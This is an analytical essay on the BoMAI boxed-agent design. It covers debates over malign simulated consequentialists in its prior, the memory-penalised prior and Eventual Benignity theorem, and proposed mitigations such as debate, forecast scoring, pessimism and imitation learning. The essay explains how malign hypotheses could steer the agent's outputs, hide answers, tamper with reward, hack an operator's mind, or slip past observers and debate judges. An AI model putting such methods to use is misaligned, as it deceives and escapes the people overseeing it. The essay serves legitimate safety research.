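His example assumes that an honest simulation of the room takes at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode and that β is below 0.999. The penalty then divides the honest model's weight by at least e to the power 10¹², or more than a trillion bits. A rival program could simulate the same physics beforehand, work out the right prediction for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes, and store the answers in a table. Looking up an answer is fast, so the rival would avoid most of the penalty. It would need only a few more bits than the honest program, mainly to specify N.

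An enormous number can take few bits to specify, as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ does. Christiano calculated that the honest simulation would overtake the tables only once N exceeded BB(10¹²). BB is the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a halting program of a given size can run, and it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Until N passed that threshold, the time penalty would do nothing. Long before that, BoMAI would have become extremely capable, and Christiano thought that simulated consequentialists would probably have taken over its predictions.

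When he gave his one-in-five estimate for consequentialists dominating the prior, Cohen said he had thought about precomputed predictions but had not noticed how bad the problem was before the limit. He awarded Christiano $90 for the comment. In May 2019 he changed the prior to count the number of states in the world-model's own Turing machine instead of the length of a program that could generate the machine. A large table needs a large machine, so a short generating program could no longer give such a machine a high prior weight.

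### Slow scientists who invent fast predictors

Wei Dai's simulated alien intelligence came up in the same discussion because of a problem with quantum physics. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponential time to simulate a quantum system exactly. Because of the penalty on time, BoMAI would probably use faster approximations of the operator for a very long while, and Dai thought the simulated aliens could invent them.

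Cohen first replied that simulating the aliens as well as their algorithm would take longer than running the algorithm alone. He was 75% confident that evolving life inside a program would slow it down drastically, and 97% confident that running an algorithm inside a simulated world would take at least twice as long as running it directly. On Christiano's figures, doubling 10¹⁵ steps would add a penalty of about 1.4 trillion bits, far more than the alien simulation could gain by being a shorter program.

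Dai answered that β must be very close to 1 for BoMAI to adopt slow, accurate models within a reasonable time. The aliens' extra slowness would then hardly matter, and program length would decide between the models. Christiano added that the aliens might avoid the slowdown. If the simulated physics contained a bug that let its inhabitants run code directly on the underlying machine, their predictions would run as fast as any other model's, and such a bug would add very little to the program's length. Dai noted that some machines offer no way to run new code at full speed, and Christiano agreed.

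Christiano also explained why the aliens' program could be shorter. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to specify and a good fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program that contains the approximation must include all N bits. Aliens who know the physics can work out the approximation by reasoning, so their program only has to specify the physics and the aliens. Cohen replied that a short program could "do science" in this way without containing anyone who would later turn treacherous, and that adding the treacherous turn would make it longer. But Christiano expected any short program that was good at this kind of reasoning to be no better than some consequentialist. He thought the only good arguments for safety applied when the penalty on time was so steep that simplicity hardly counted, because such a penalty would exclude all reasoning.

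Cohen and Dai did not settle this, but Cohen saw that one of his concessions to Dai weakened his reply. If the aliens favour worlds that they can take over and that are worth taking over, an honest program would not otherwise make the same selection. A program that reproduced this selection without simulating the aliens might therefore be longer than one that simulated them.

### The two-phase machine

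In February 2020, Cohen announced that the prior was "totally different, and much better". The published version of their first paper penalises memory instead of time. In Cohen and colleagues' construction, each world-model is a Turing machine with five tapes:

- an action tape, from which it reads BoMAI's texts
- a noise tape of random bits, which lets it make probabilistic predictions
- an output tape, on which it writes predicted observations and rewards
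- a work tape of limited length, with ℓ cells
- a second work tape of unlimited length

While the machine is predicting an episode, it cannot move along the unlimited tape, so it has to do almost all its work in the ℓ cells. Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape freely but cannot write any output. Cohen and colleagues reason that an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode because the room is closed. When the door opens, the model can retrieve its record of the outside world and update it.

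The memory model cannot do this. To predict the reward for a text before the episode ends, it has to compute the text's effects outside the room, and that computation has to fit on the limited tape along with its simulation of the room. The prior reduces a model's weight for each tape cell it needs.

The 2020 version makes the weight proportional to β^ℓ and leaves open how it depends on the rest of the machine. Cohen and colleagues filled this gap in 2021 with

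w(ν) ∝ β^(ℓ + log₂ S) ÷ (S² × N_S)

where S is the number of internal states of the machine and N_S is the number of machines with that many states. The exponent, ℓ + log₂ S, is the model's *space*. It includes log₂ S because a machine can also remember things by which state it is in, and doubling the number of states is as good as adding a cell. The division by S² × N_S favours machines with fewer states, which is the ordinary preference for simple programs.

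Each extra cell a model uses adds log₂(1/β) bits to its starting penalty. Using ten more cells than a rival therefore adds 10 bits if β is ½ and about 100 bits if β is 1/1,000.

This construction works well against Christiano's tables. A machine could still calculate a table between episodes, but it couldn't search the table during an episode without copying it onto the limited tape. The construction works much less well against slow scientists. A simulated civilisation can use unlimited time and memory between episodes without penalty, so Cohen's argument that the aliens would be too slow no longer applies to anything they do while the room is empty.

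### What the theorem proves

The proof needs a definition of "benign" that works for any program, even one that nobody can interpret. Cohen and colleagues therefore define it by the rewards that a world-model predicts. A *real-world feature* is any rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to some or all states of the world. One example is the reward the operator has just entered. A world-model *models* a feature if, for every possible sequence of texts, its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's values in reality. So if BoMAI maximises reward in that model, it is maximising the feature in the world.

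A world-model is benign if it models a feature that does not depend causally on outside events that depend on this episode's texts. The reward the operator enters is such a feature, because it is determined inside the room. The definition is meant to exclude the number in the memory cell a year later. A model that corresponds to nothing recognisable in the world is also non-benign.

The *Space Requirements Assumption* connects this definition to the penalty. Let μ be the true world-model, which is accurate for all texts. The assumption is that any non-benign model whose on-policy predictions are accurate enough uses more space than μ. The accuracy condition is strict. Given what BoMAI actually does, the model's probability for any future event, over all later episodes together, must be within a small margin ε of the true one. The reasoning is that an accurate model must already simulate the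 room, and also simulating the outside world takes extra memory.

Cohen and colleagues then prove a lemma about models that use more space than μ:

1. Combine all these heavier models into one averaged model that has their total weight. If any of them is the leading hypothesis, the averaged model is ahead of μ too.
2. A false model can outperform the true one by luck, but rarely by much. The probability that the averaged model fits the data at least c times as well as μ infinitely often is at most 1/c.
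3. Choose β small enough for μ to start with more than c times the weight of the averaged model. The probability that heavier models lead infinitely often is then less than 1/c.

A head start of 20 bits, for example, brings this probability below about one in a million. Dai had worried that, under the earlier prior, malign models would get more chances to win as BoMAI considered more complicated hypotheses. Cohen answered that a single β worked for all of them. The later proof achieves this through the averaging in step 1.

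The theorem, called Eventual Benignity, is proved by contradiction. Marcus Hutter proved in 2009 that, with probability 1, the leading hypothesis eventually becomes accurate on-policy, provided the truth is on the list. Suppose a non-benign hypothesis takes the lead after that. By the assumption, it uses more space than μ. But by the lemma, a small enough β makes the probability that no such hypothesis leads after some point as close to 1 as we like. So as β approaches 0, the probability that every leading hypothesis is benign from some episode onwards approaches 1.

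The argument is valid, but the β it needs could be extremely small. In the 2020 version, suppose the prior gives the true machine a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ before any penalty for memory. Giving that machine a 20-bit advantage over all models that use more memory then requires a β of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, which is a penalty of 1,020 bits per memory cell. The proof needs a penalty this strong, but a milder one might be enough in practice.

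A severe penalty also favours every model that uses less memory than the true one. With this β, a model that uses 100 fewer cells gains an advantage of 102,000 bits. The lemma doesn't exclude such a model, because it isn't heavy. BoMAI would have to see it make about 15,000 blatant errors, at 6.6 bits each, to overcome that advantage. Honest approximations of the same size get the same advantage, so the penalty doesn't favour simulated beings over them. But if a small model is malign, BoMAI gets rid of it by the trial and error that Cohen had hoped to avoid.

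### Cohen's answer to off-policy steering

Shah's model falsely predicts zero reward for texts that compete with the one it favours. Cohen replied under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that this describes a family of models, one for each way of choosing the favoured text. He argued that the proof's assumption excludes the models that choose the text for its effects outside the room, because their predicted reward depends on outside events that depend on BoMAI's actions, and that the rest are benign.

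Shah first doubted that the theory covered his model because, he wrote, the false zeros did not depend causally on anything outside the room. He later withdrew the doubt in a note that referred readers to Cohen's answer. They were discussing the 2019 version, whose assumption was about wasted computing time. The analysis below applies Cohen's answer to the definitions published in 2020 and 2021, and its conclusions are neither Cohen's nor Shah's.

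One manipulative hypothesis hides text A so that BoMAI will send text B. Its predicted rewards match this feature: the number the operator enters if the screen shows B or something the mentor might write, and 0 otherwise. The screen and the operator are both in the room, so the feature depends only on what happens before the door opens. The hypothesis is therefore benign according to the published definition.

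The beings' reasons for choosing B make no difference to this. Suppose they picked B because they expect it to lead people to build a particular machine. If the operator loses the proposal on the way home and nobody builds the machine, the feature keeps the same value, because the beings' choice depended on a forecast of outside events that they made inside their own universe. The definition is about causes in the real world, and the later events cause nothing in the room, so Cohen's first group should not treat dependence on a forecast as dependence on the events themselves.

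So the theorem could be true even if a model of this kind remains the leading model forever. Cohen and colleagues conclude that BoMAI is unambitious if it plans with a benign model, and this is right about BoMAI's own aims, since it would send B only because it expects a high reward before the door opens. But someone else would have selected B for its effects after the door opens, and the definition of "benign" places no limit on that.

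The memory model may even satisfy the published definition of a feature. Suppose some texts would lead to tampering if they appeared on the screen. A feature could equal 1 when the screen shows one of those texts, and otherwise equal the number the operator enters. Events inside the room also determine this feature's value, and it gives the same predictions as the memory model. If tampering succeeds only sometimes, the feature could also depend on a random event in the room with matching probabilities. Cohen and colleagues clearly did not intend this, and they acknowledge that making their idea of a feature mathematically precise would be an enormous project.

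A commenter had raised a similar difficulty in 2019, asking whether one could always find another feature arbitrarily close to the intended one. Cohen replied that there are only finitely many short English sentences, so he seems to have meant only features that people could describe briefly. The published definition has no such limit. Restoring the limit would rule out contrived features like these and make both Shah's model and the memory model non-benign. The theorem would then exclude Shah's model if the Space Requirements Assumption held for it.

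### Whether steering takes more memory

On this stricter reading, the assumption has to hold for every accurate model that steers BoMAI. The argument for it is strongest when the beings think during the episode. If they have to simulate the effects of each possible answer while the operator waits, they must use the limited tape, and an honest model with the same simulation of the room would need fewer cells.

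But beings who plan ahead can do most of this work between episodes. Their universe can run on the unlimited tape for as long as they need to study our world, compare possible texts and decide what they want BoMAI to write. Before the episode begins, they need to leave only a predictor of the room and an instruction on the limited tape. A 64-bit fingerprint, for example, would usually be enough to recognise text B. The extra penalty would be roughly 64 bits if β were ½, or about 65,000 bits at the extreme β above.

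Those 64 cells still incur a penalty, and if everything else were equal the assumption would be true. The beings would also have to commit themselves before the operator asked a question. They could predict the question, or use a general instruction such as favouring research plans that rely on a certain method, but they would have less control than if they could decide after seeing the question. The memory penalty therefore makes precise steering harder, but it doesn't heavily penalise steering in general.

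A steering model can also save memory, so other things may not be equal. Shah noted that answering 0 for texts nobody will send saves computing time, and the reply was that only on-policy computation counted. But under the later prior, ℓ is the length of a tape that must be long enough for every prediction the model makes. Suppose some text that nobody will ever send would put the operator into a state that takes 100 more cells to simulate than any state that occurs. A steering model could leave out those 100 cells, add 64 for its instruction, and use 36 fewer than μ. It would be accurate on-policy and non-benign, so the assumption would be false.

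Nobody knows whether texts differ in this way. Most of the memory might be used to represent the operator's body and the contents of the room, which hardly depend on what the screen shows. But the assumption compares models that are accurate on-policy with one that is accurate everywhere, which favors any model that leaves out what BoMAI won't test.

The operator's mind might offer another way to save tape. David Krueger, another participant in the 2019 discussion, observed that people imagine the consequences of their choices before making them, so a model may need to simulate imagined future events to predict what the operator will type. Cohen agreed that some of this computation could also help predict the real future, but he expected the operator to imagine far less than a model would need for that. His answer is good for models that must predict the future correctly, as the memory model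 must, but a steering model needs less. If the simulated operator already has a rough picture of what a research proposal would lead to, the beings could use that picture to choose between proposals, using hardly any more tape.

These points do not invalidate the proof. Under the published definition of "benign", the theorem does not exclude Shah's model. If we read the definition more strictly, the theorem excludes his model only if a certain assumption holds. Planning between episodes makes that assumption less certain, and savings on untested texts might make it false.

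### The evidence from OpenAI Gym

Cohen and colleagues used OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks with a public leaderboard, to test a very general form of the assumption, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They measured an environment's size by the number of variables that describe its state, and an agent's memory by the width of the widest hidden layer in its neural network. In each environment, they took the agent with the narrowest network among those that had scored above the median. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels.

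| Environment | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width tends to increase with the number of variables, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 across the ten environments. The two versions of BipedalWalker have the same number of variables, yet one network is four times as wide as the other, so width probably depends on a task's difficulty as well as its size.

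These figures provide little evidence about the assumption the theorem needs. The networks choose actions, and an agent can act well without predicting everything in its environment. The people who built the networks also chose their widths, and had no particular reason to find the smallest network that would work. Scoring above the median on a leaderboard is also much easier than predicting the whole future to within a small ε.

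The comparison is also between separate tasks, while the assumption concerns one environment inside another, the room and the world around it. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no existing data on this. They present their figures as a sign that people can study the assumption empirically and "certainly do not claim to settle the matter".

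Even that experiment would test only the memory model's side of the problem. Testing the case of simulated beings would require training models that can compute freely between episodes but have little memory during them. Researchers could then measure how much extra memory a model needs to favour one answer for its later effects, and whether it saves memory by neglecting answers that nobody tries. A small artificial environment might be enough, since the test concerns the difference in memory, not intelligence.

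### Trouble before the limit

Even if the assumption is true, the theorem guarantees only that there is some episode after which every leading hypothesis is benign, and it gives no way to calculate which episode that is. When Dai asked about this under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen replied that the closest thing to a discussion was an appendix he had not yet thought through carefully.

The discussion also brought out an assumption that the paper had left unstated. The theorem is about an endless series of episodes, so it assumes that no disaster stops people from running them. A disaster that ended the series at episode 40 would therefore not contradict the theorem. When Dai asked whether the paper mentioned this assumption, Cohen said he didn't think it did and thanked him for pointing it out.

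Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in the early period, BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that mentor-led episodes could reinforce this. They expect it to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also suggest that if BoMAI is almost certain to become unambitious in the end, "everything is conspiring" to make it so from the beginning. Dai objected that this would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control BoMAI in the meantime. Cohen agreed, but didn't believe they could control it.

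The informal argument holds for BoMAI's own plans but not for plans that simulated beings make inside a hypothesis. A malign hypothesis can correctly predict that reward stops when the door opens without putting itself at a disadvantage. The beings also don't need to wait for BoMAI to model the outside world, because they may have already modeled it themselves.

Cohen had another reason for optimism, based on letting the mentor lead many episodes at the start. In the 2019 version, he argued, a model could then be malign only if its on-policy predictions were still inaccurate, so BoMAI, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only if it was confused. He couldn't think of a dangerous model that might plausibly be the leading model during that period. He didn't put much weight on this, since it had taken him months to notice the memory model.

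A malign hypothesis can, however, predict accurately until one important episode, and under the theorem, that episode is a single exception among infinitely many episodes. Dai thought the design needed either a guarantee that every episode is benign or a limit on the harm the exceptions could do, and Cohen and colleagues prove neither.

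## Choosing changes to the design and seeing what each leaves open

Designers can try to stop simulated beings at four points: the prior weight of their hypothesis, that hypothesis's influence on BoMAI, the operator's mind, and the outputs that people use. But most proposals aim to fix BoMAI's own incentives and may not also constrain simulated beings.

### Shorter answers

The simplest change is to limit what BoMAI can show on the screen, which caps how much information the simulated agents can send out.

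| What leaves the room | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit |
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers, one per episode | 1,000 bits |
| One text of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space | about 4,755 bits |

The last figure counts every possible string, and almost all of them are gibberish that would earn nothing. But the beings only need a choice among texts that earn full reward. If one string in 2⁴⁷⁰⁰ earned full reward, there would still be about 2⁵⁵ to choose from, giving the beings 55 bits of influence without losing any reward. A yes-or-no answer limits them to one bit, as long as BoMAI can't also choose when to answer, since the timing would carry information too.

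Short answers also make steering harder. Rohin Shah's hypothesis relies on texts that the mentor would never write, and a yes-or-no format has none. The mentor will sometimes write yes and sometimes no, so a hypothesis that is regularly wrong about either will lose weight. But the beings can still predict honestly until one important question comes up, and lie about that.

Limiting the AI to a bare yes or no makes it much less useful, because the operator has to enter the reward before the door opens and has no argument to judge. Unless someone in the room can check the answer, the one with the highest expected reward will tend to be the one the operator already believed.

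Asking many short questions brings back some of the danger. The answers to a thousand two-option questions carry as much information as a text of about 210 characters, and the same simulated beings may shape all of them. An operator who developed a machine through a thousand such choices could arrive at any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ designs. But people would have written every option, so the beings could only combine parts that people had thought of.

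### Watching or replacing the operator

One easy change is to let the operator enter a single total reward, as Wei Dai suggested in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Michael Cohen agreed that entering the reward could also end the episode. BoMAI would then have no reason to keep a sick operator in the room. This corrects BoMAI's incentives but doesn't change those of the simulated beings.

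Cohen also sketched a room divided in half. One operator deals with BoMAI, and a second watches the first for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate across the divide. The second operator's only power is to end the episode immediately. In another version, the second operator can also set the episode's rewards to 0.

An observer constrains the beings. If their hypothesis accurately predicts the observer's reactions, BoMAI will avoid texts that cause alarm. If it doesn't, the hypothesis loses weight when the observer steps in. But an operator who is coming to accept a harmful worldview may look just like one who is learning something, and by the time the observer notices a problem, the operator has already read the text that caused it. An observer who watches only the operator also cannot detect that a research proposal has a hidden side effect.

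The commenter who thought BoMAI's safety came from mind-hacking objected that such precautions could backfire, because an operator who is hard to hack and reluctant to give full reward gives BoMAI more reason to look for another way out, such as using its circuits to affect matter outside the box. Cohen again relied on the box being secure.

For tasks that a program can score, designers can leave the operator out, so nobody reads the text during the episode. A program's scores are also more predictable than a person's, so the beings lose more bits when they exaggerate a reward. When a person gave text C a reward of 1 half the time, the beings could raise its expected reward from 0.50 to 0.61 while losing about 0.036 bits per trial. Suppose instead that a program always gives C exactly 0.50, and that the true world-model assigns this probability 1. To reach 0.61, the beings have to predict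 a 22% chance of a score of 1, and they lose 0.36 bits each time the score turns out to be 0.50. A 20-bit lead then lasts about 55 trials instead of 559.

The output still has to leave the room, and people may use it without seeing all its effects. The safest output is a bare verdict. BoMAI could look for a proof of a particular theorem, and the computer could check the proof, erase it and report only whether it passed. If the checker is sound, no hypothesis can make a false theorem pass. The beings could still hide a valid proof from BoMAI, so people would learn little from a failure, but they could trust a success whatever produced it. They would not learn why the theorem is true, though, and nobody has a comparable checker for cancer research proposals.

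### Debate inside the room

Cohen and colleagues (2021) describe two variants of BoMAI that aim for correct answers instead of merely convincing ones. One puts the two debaters of *AI Safety via Debate* inside the sealed room, with the operator as judge of a yes-or-no question. One agent gets the reward if the operator decides yes and the other if the operator decides no, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. They hope that a false argument will rarely survive an intelligent opponent looking for flaws in it.

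Dai pointed out that two such agents would seem to have to simulate each other, which is impossible. Cohen suggested that each could use a world-model that takes both agents' texts as input, and plan as though its opponent would always write whatever was most inconvenient.

It is harder to decide what the judge should do when one debater accuses the other of hacking the judge's mind. If the judge keeps reading to hear the defence, a real attack may succeed. Cohen proposed that the judge should stop reading and flip coins, giving the accuser a 25% chance of winning. Dai replied that this would reward mind-hacking, because a debater whose opponent exposed the attack would still win 75% of the time. Each debater might then try to hack the judge before the other did.

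Cohen fell back on an assumption that he attributed to the debate proposal, that confusing a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt to do so. Dai couldn't find an argument for this in the paper. He noted that the assumption would be false if people had a weakness like the software bugs that let an attacker take over a computer with a single message.

Even if the assumption is true, debate constrains the agents but not necessarily the beings. Two debaters with opposite goals who start with the same prior and see the same history will have the same leading hypothesis, so their expectations come from the same source. Suppose one argues for releasing a new AI system, and the other could win by pointing out a hidden flaw. Beings who want the system released can predict that the judge will ignore the flaw. The second debater will then use a weaker argument, and because it never mentions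 the flaw, nobody tests the prediction.

One participant suggested weighting debates about such decisions towards the safer option. This would also hinder the beings if they wanted the system released, because their arguments would have to persuade the judge despite the weighting.

### Scoring the agent on the operator's forecasts

In the other variant, BoMAI gets no reward from the operator. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability that it will happen. People later record whether it did. BoMAI tries to maximise the expected value of

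log(*c*) if the event happens, or log(1 − *c*) if it doesn't,

where *c* is the probability the operator entered. This rule rewards accuracy. Suppose BoMAI believes that an event has a 90% chance of happening. Using logarithms to base 2, it expects a score of −1 if the operator enters 0.50, −0.68 if the operator enters 0.99, and −0.47 if the operator enters 0.90. It therefore does best by writing whatever brings the operator to 0.90.

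BoMAI might try to rig the events instead, so Cohen and colleagues give it a separate way to predict the log of results. It forecasts the log as a plain sequence that doesn't depend on its own texts, so its model includes no way to influence the log. They still need the sealed room because an agent outside it might replace the operator with a better forecaster.

Cohen had described an earlier version in the forum discussion. He expected that, with a crude scoring rule, it would tell people to predict that every proposed drug would fail, since most do. It might answer a question about curing cancer by saying that the operator had more to learn about economics. He thought choosing forecasting tasks related to the question would make a relevant answer more likely.

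This variant gives BoMAI much less reason to deceive the operator, but it gives the beings a second predictor to corrupt. If they controlled the log forecast, they could make BoMAI believe that a dangerous design was 90% likely to be safe, and BoMAI would then try to convince the operator of this. The log forecast also averages over hypotheses, so the influence of many malign hypotheses could add up, which BoMAI's usual planning rule prevents.

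False forecasts lose weight once the results come in, so this design has a check on claims about the outside world, which the original lacks. But the check may come years after someone has built the machine. Meanwhile, the log gives the beings regular news from outside, and their ignorance of the wider world was one of the few things that limited their plans.

### Raising the computation allowance slowly

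Other proposals try to keep malign hypotheses from ever leading. Under the 2019 prior, which penalised computing time, a severe enough penalty makes BoMAI harmless because its leading hypothesis only copies random bits to the output. As designers relax the penalty, the leading hypothesis can compute more and BoMAI becomes more useful. Cohen suggested starting with a penalty severe enough to make BoMAI harmless, then relaxing it only until BoMAI was good enough.

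Dai doubted that this would work unless the designers knew how wide the safe and useful band is, because they could miss it by raising the allowance too quickly. He also asked whether the band exists at all, since there may be no setting that makes BoMAI capable of answering a question like how to build a safe unbounded AGI without letting malign hypotheses take the lead.

He then noticed that BoMAI will eventually favor slower and slower models, however large the fixed penalty is. The prior applies the penalty only once, while the advantage of a more accurate model grows with every episode.

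In reply, Cohen proposed a rising minimum on the number of steps a world-model uses. Designers would keep a safe penalty on time, wait until BoMAI had enough data for human-level performance, and then exclude every world-model that used fewer than *s* steps per episode. They would start *s* at 1 and multiply it by a constant after each episode until BoMAI reached human level. Cohen thought some multiplier above 1 should be safe if a malign model always takes, say, twice as long as an honest one of the same quality.

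Designers could raise *s* in small steps without needing too many episodes. Going from 1 to 10¹⁵, Paul Christiano's lower bound for an honest simulation of the room, takes 86 episodes with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3,500 with a multiplier of 1.01. But they couldn't tell from BoMAI's performance whether they had raised *s* too far, since a malign hypothesis can also perform at human level. Dai and Christiano had already disputed Cohen's assumption about the slowdown.

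The proposal fits the later prior even less well, because that prior doesn't penalize computation between episodes. Designers could instead raise the limit on memory, but a steering model might need only about 64 more cells than an honest model of the same quality, or even fewer cells than the honest one. Simulating a room takes an enormous number of cells, so a safe range 64 cells wide would be very hard to hit.

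### Building the anthropic update into the prior

Cohen mentioned "trying to do the anthropic update ourselves" as another way to get ahead of the simulated beings. If the prior already favoured data streams that feed important decisions, the beings would gain less by favouring them too.

The obvious method, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by how likely its predictions are to be used in an important decision, achieves nothing. An honest and a malign hypothesis that have both reproduced the operator's typing describe the same data stream, so they get the same factor.

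Designers could instead write the direct program from Cohen's estimates, which samples only streams that matter, and give it half of the prior weight. Its penalty would then be 1 bit instead of 30. On Cohen's figures, this raises its lead over the malign hypothesis from 51 bits to 80. On the narrower estimates that follow from Christiano's search for signals, the malign hypothesis would go from between 10 bits ahead and 20 behind to between 19 and 49 behind, which is enough to change the outcome. But if the malign hypothesis leads by 100 bits, as Christiano thought possible, a 29-bit change makes little difference.

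But the direct program draws its streams from a universal prior, which also contains the beings. Dai noted that such a sample might itself be a computation in which aliens are trying to take over our world. This would be rare on Cohen's figures but usual on Christiano's. Designers would also need a formal definition of an important decision. If they had one, the change would reduce BoMAI's usefulness by almost nothing, because it doesn't restrict what BoMAI can write.

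### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

BoMAI is easy to steer because it believes one hypothesis completely. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many hypotheses. It selects world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold *b*, such as 95%. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it follows the plan for which this worst case is best. It hands control to a mentor when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better, or when every plan has a worst case of zero.

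Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor is choosing the action, is at least

1 − (1 − *b*) ÷ (c_E × w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world-model and c_E is a constant that depends on E. The product c_E × w(μ) is the weight of a model that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as this model stays in the collection, any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. Nobody has to define E or recognise it in advance, although a program with limited resources must be able to detect it from the agent's history.

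This result holds whatever the other hypotheses contain, so it constrains simulated beings as well as the agent. But it requires *b* to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the true model's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and detecting E takes another 100 bits. To keep the risk of causing E below 1%, designers would have to set 1 − *b* to about 2⁻¹¹⁰⁷.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model's weight becomes large. That removes hypotheses that predict badly, but a malign hypothesis that errs only after training predicts as well as the true one until then. If it starts 100 bits ahead of the true model, it is still 100 bits ahead after training, so the true model's weight can't exceed 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The designers would then need a 1 − *b* of about 2⁻²⁰⁷.

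Pessimism stops the beings from steering the agent by overstating a text's reward, but not by understating it. When they predict 0.70 for text C, whose true chance is 0.50, the agent uses the lower figure and prefers the mentor's text at 0.60. The same rule handles the memory model, since the agent values tampering at no more than the honest model predicts. But when the beings predict 0 for text A, whose true chance is 0.95, the agent again uses the lower figure and sends B, the text they wanted. Any malign hypothesis in the collection can do this, whereas in BoMAI it would have to be the leading hypothesis. The beings can therefore still choose which text the agent sends, provided that text causes no event the theorem rules out.

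The theorem applies to good novelty as well as bad. The first successful treatment for a certain cancer is also an event that has never happened, and a pessimistic enough agent would probably never write the proposal that led to it. Cohen and Hutter call one of their corollaries "Change is useless". But they expect moderately pessimistic agents to outperform people, because people often overlook patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain. They also prove that the agent beats its mentor in one toy case, where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism. But if malign hypotheses have a large lead, the theorem needs settings very far from 99% confidence.

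### Asking a person when the hypotheses disagree

An agent can also ask for help when its hypotheses disagree, which tests those hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this to a learner that copies a human demonstrator and has no reward to maximise. The learner's hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, and these too could contain simulated beings.

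The learner keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the true model says the demonstrator will write yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.4, while a malign model says 0.2 and 0.8. The learner writes yes with probability 0.2, writes no with probability 0.4, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.4. Counting the demonstrator's own answers, the probability of a no rises from 0.40 to 0.56. As long as the true model is in the set, the beings can at most double the probability of any text, so text that the demonstrator would almost never write remains very unlikely. Each request for help also reduces the malign model's weight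 relative to the true one, by 0.55 bits on average in this example. If the beings tried to hide an answer, as in Shah's model, they would trigger a request for help that would expose them.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α ÷ w, where w is its prior weight. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, and admit that they have no general guidance on estimating w. They also prove that requests for help become rare, by showing that the cubes of the asking probabilities have an expected sum of at most

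|A| × α⁻³ × (24 ÷ w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α is 2⁻¹¹⁰ and the only actions are yes and no, this limit is about 10¹³¹.

The learner may do far better than the limit suggests. In a toy example, it chose restaurants for three fussy travel clients, starting with about half a million models of the demonstrator and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the models began with equal weight, the theorem would allow a sum of about 10⁵⁰. However, none of those models was a schemer. According to the paper, early demonstrations usually make w large, except when many models agree with the truth for a long time and each departs from it at a different step. Malign hypotheses that are waiting for different moments would behave this way.

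In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post about this work, Cohen presented the method as a bound on what such hidden optimisers could accomplish and did not promise that eliminating them would be easy in practice. Copying makes the AI less useful, since a learner that copies a cancer researcher will propose what the researcher would have proposed. However, people could run many copies or let one work for a very long time.

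Later work tries to recover some of the lost ability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that keeping a reward-maximising agent close to a prediction of what a trusted person would do can fail to restrain it when the prediction comes from a Bayesian learner. They found some evidence of this when they fine-tuned a language model. They propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An agent following the second rule could choose the best of the things a person might write, so it would be more useful than a pure imitator, though less inventive than people hope BoMAI would be.

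Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including Christiano's 2016 argument. Anyone concerned mainly with extinction would then have reason to prefer imitation to BoMAI. Their conclusion does not rule out smaller manipulations, however, and the formal guarantee still depends on choosing α without knowing how far ahead the malign models are.

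| Change | Operator | Outputs | Steering | Prior weight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | Little room to persuade | 1 bit per episode | No unusual texts to hide | No effect | No explanations or proposals |
| Second observer | Catches visible manipulation only | No effect | No effect | No effect | Ends some harmless episodes |
| Automated reward | Nobody reads the text during the episode | Safe if only a sound verdict leaves | Exaggeration costs more | No effect | Only tasks a program can score |
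| Debate in the room | Helps if exposing a trick is easier than playing one | Fewer false answers if the leading hypothesis is honest | No effect if debaters share a leading hypothesis | No effect | Only yes-or-no questions |
| Scoring on forecasts | Removes much of BoMAI's motive to deceive | No limit | Adds a second predictor to corrupt | No effect | Only questions tied to events people can check |
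| Raising the computation allowance | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps if malign models are slower | BoMAI may have to stop before it is useful |
| Anthropic update in the prior | No effect | No effect | No effect | Up to 29 bits on Cohen's figures | Needs a definition nobody has |
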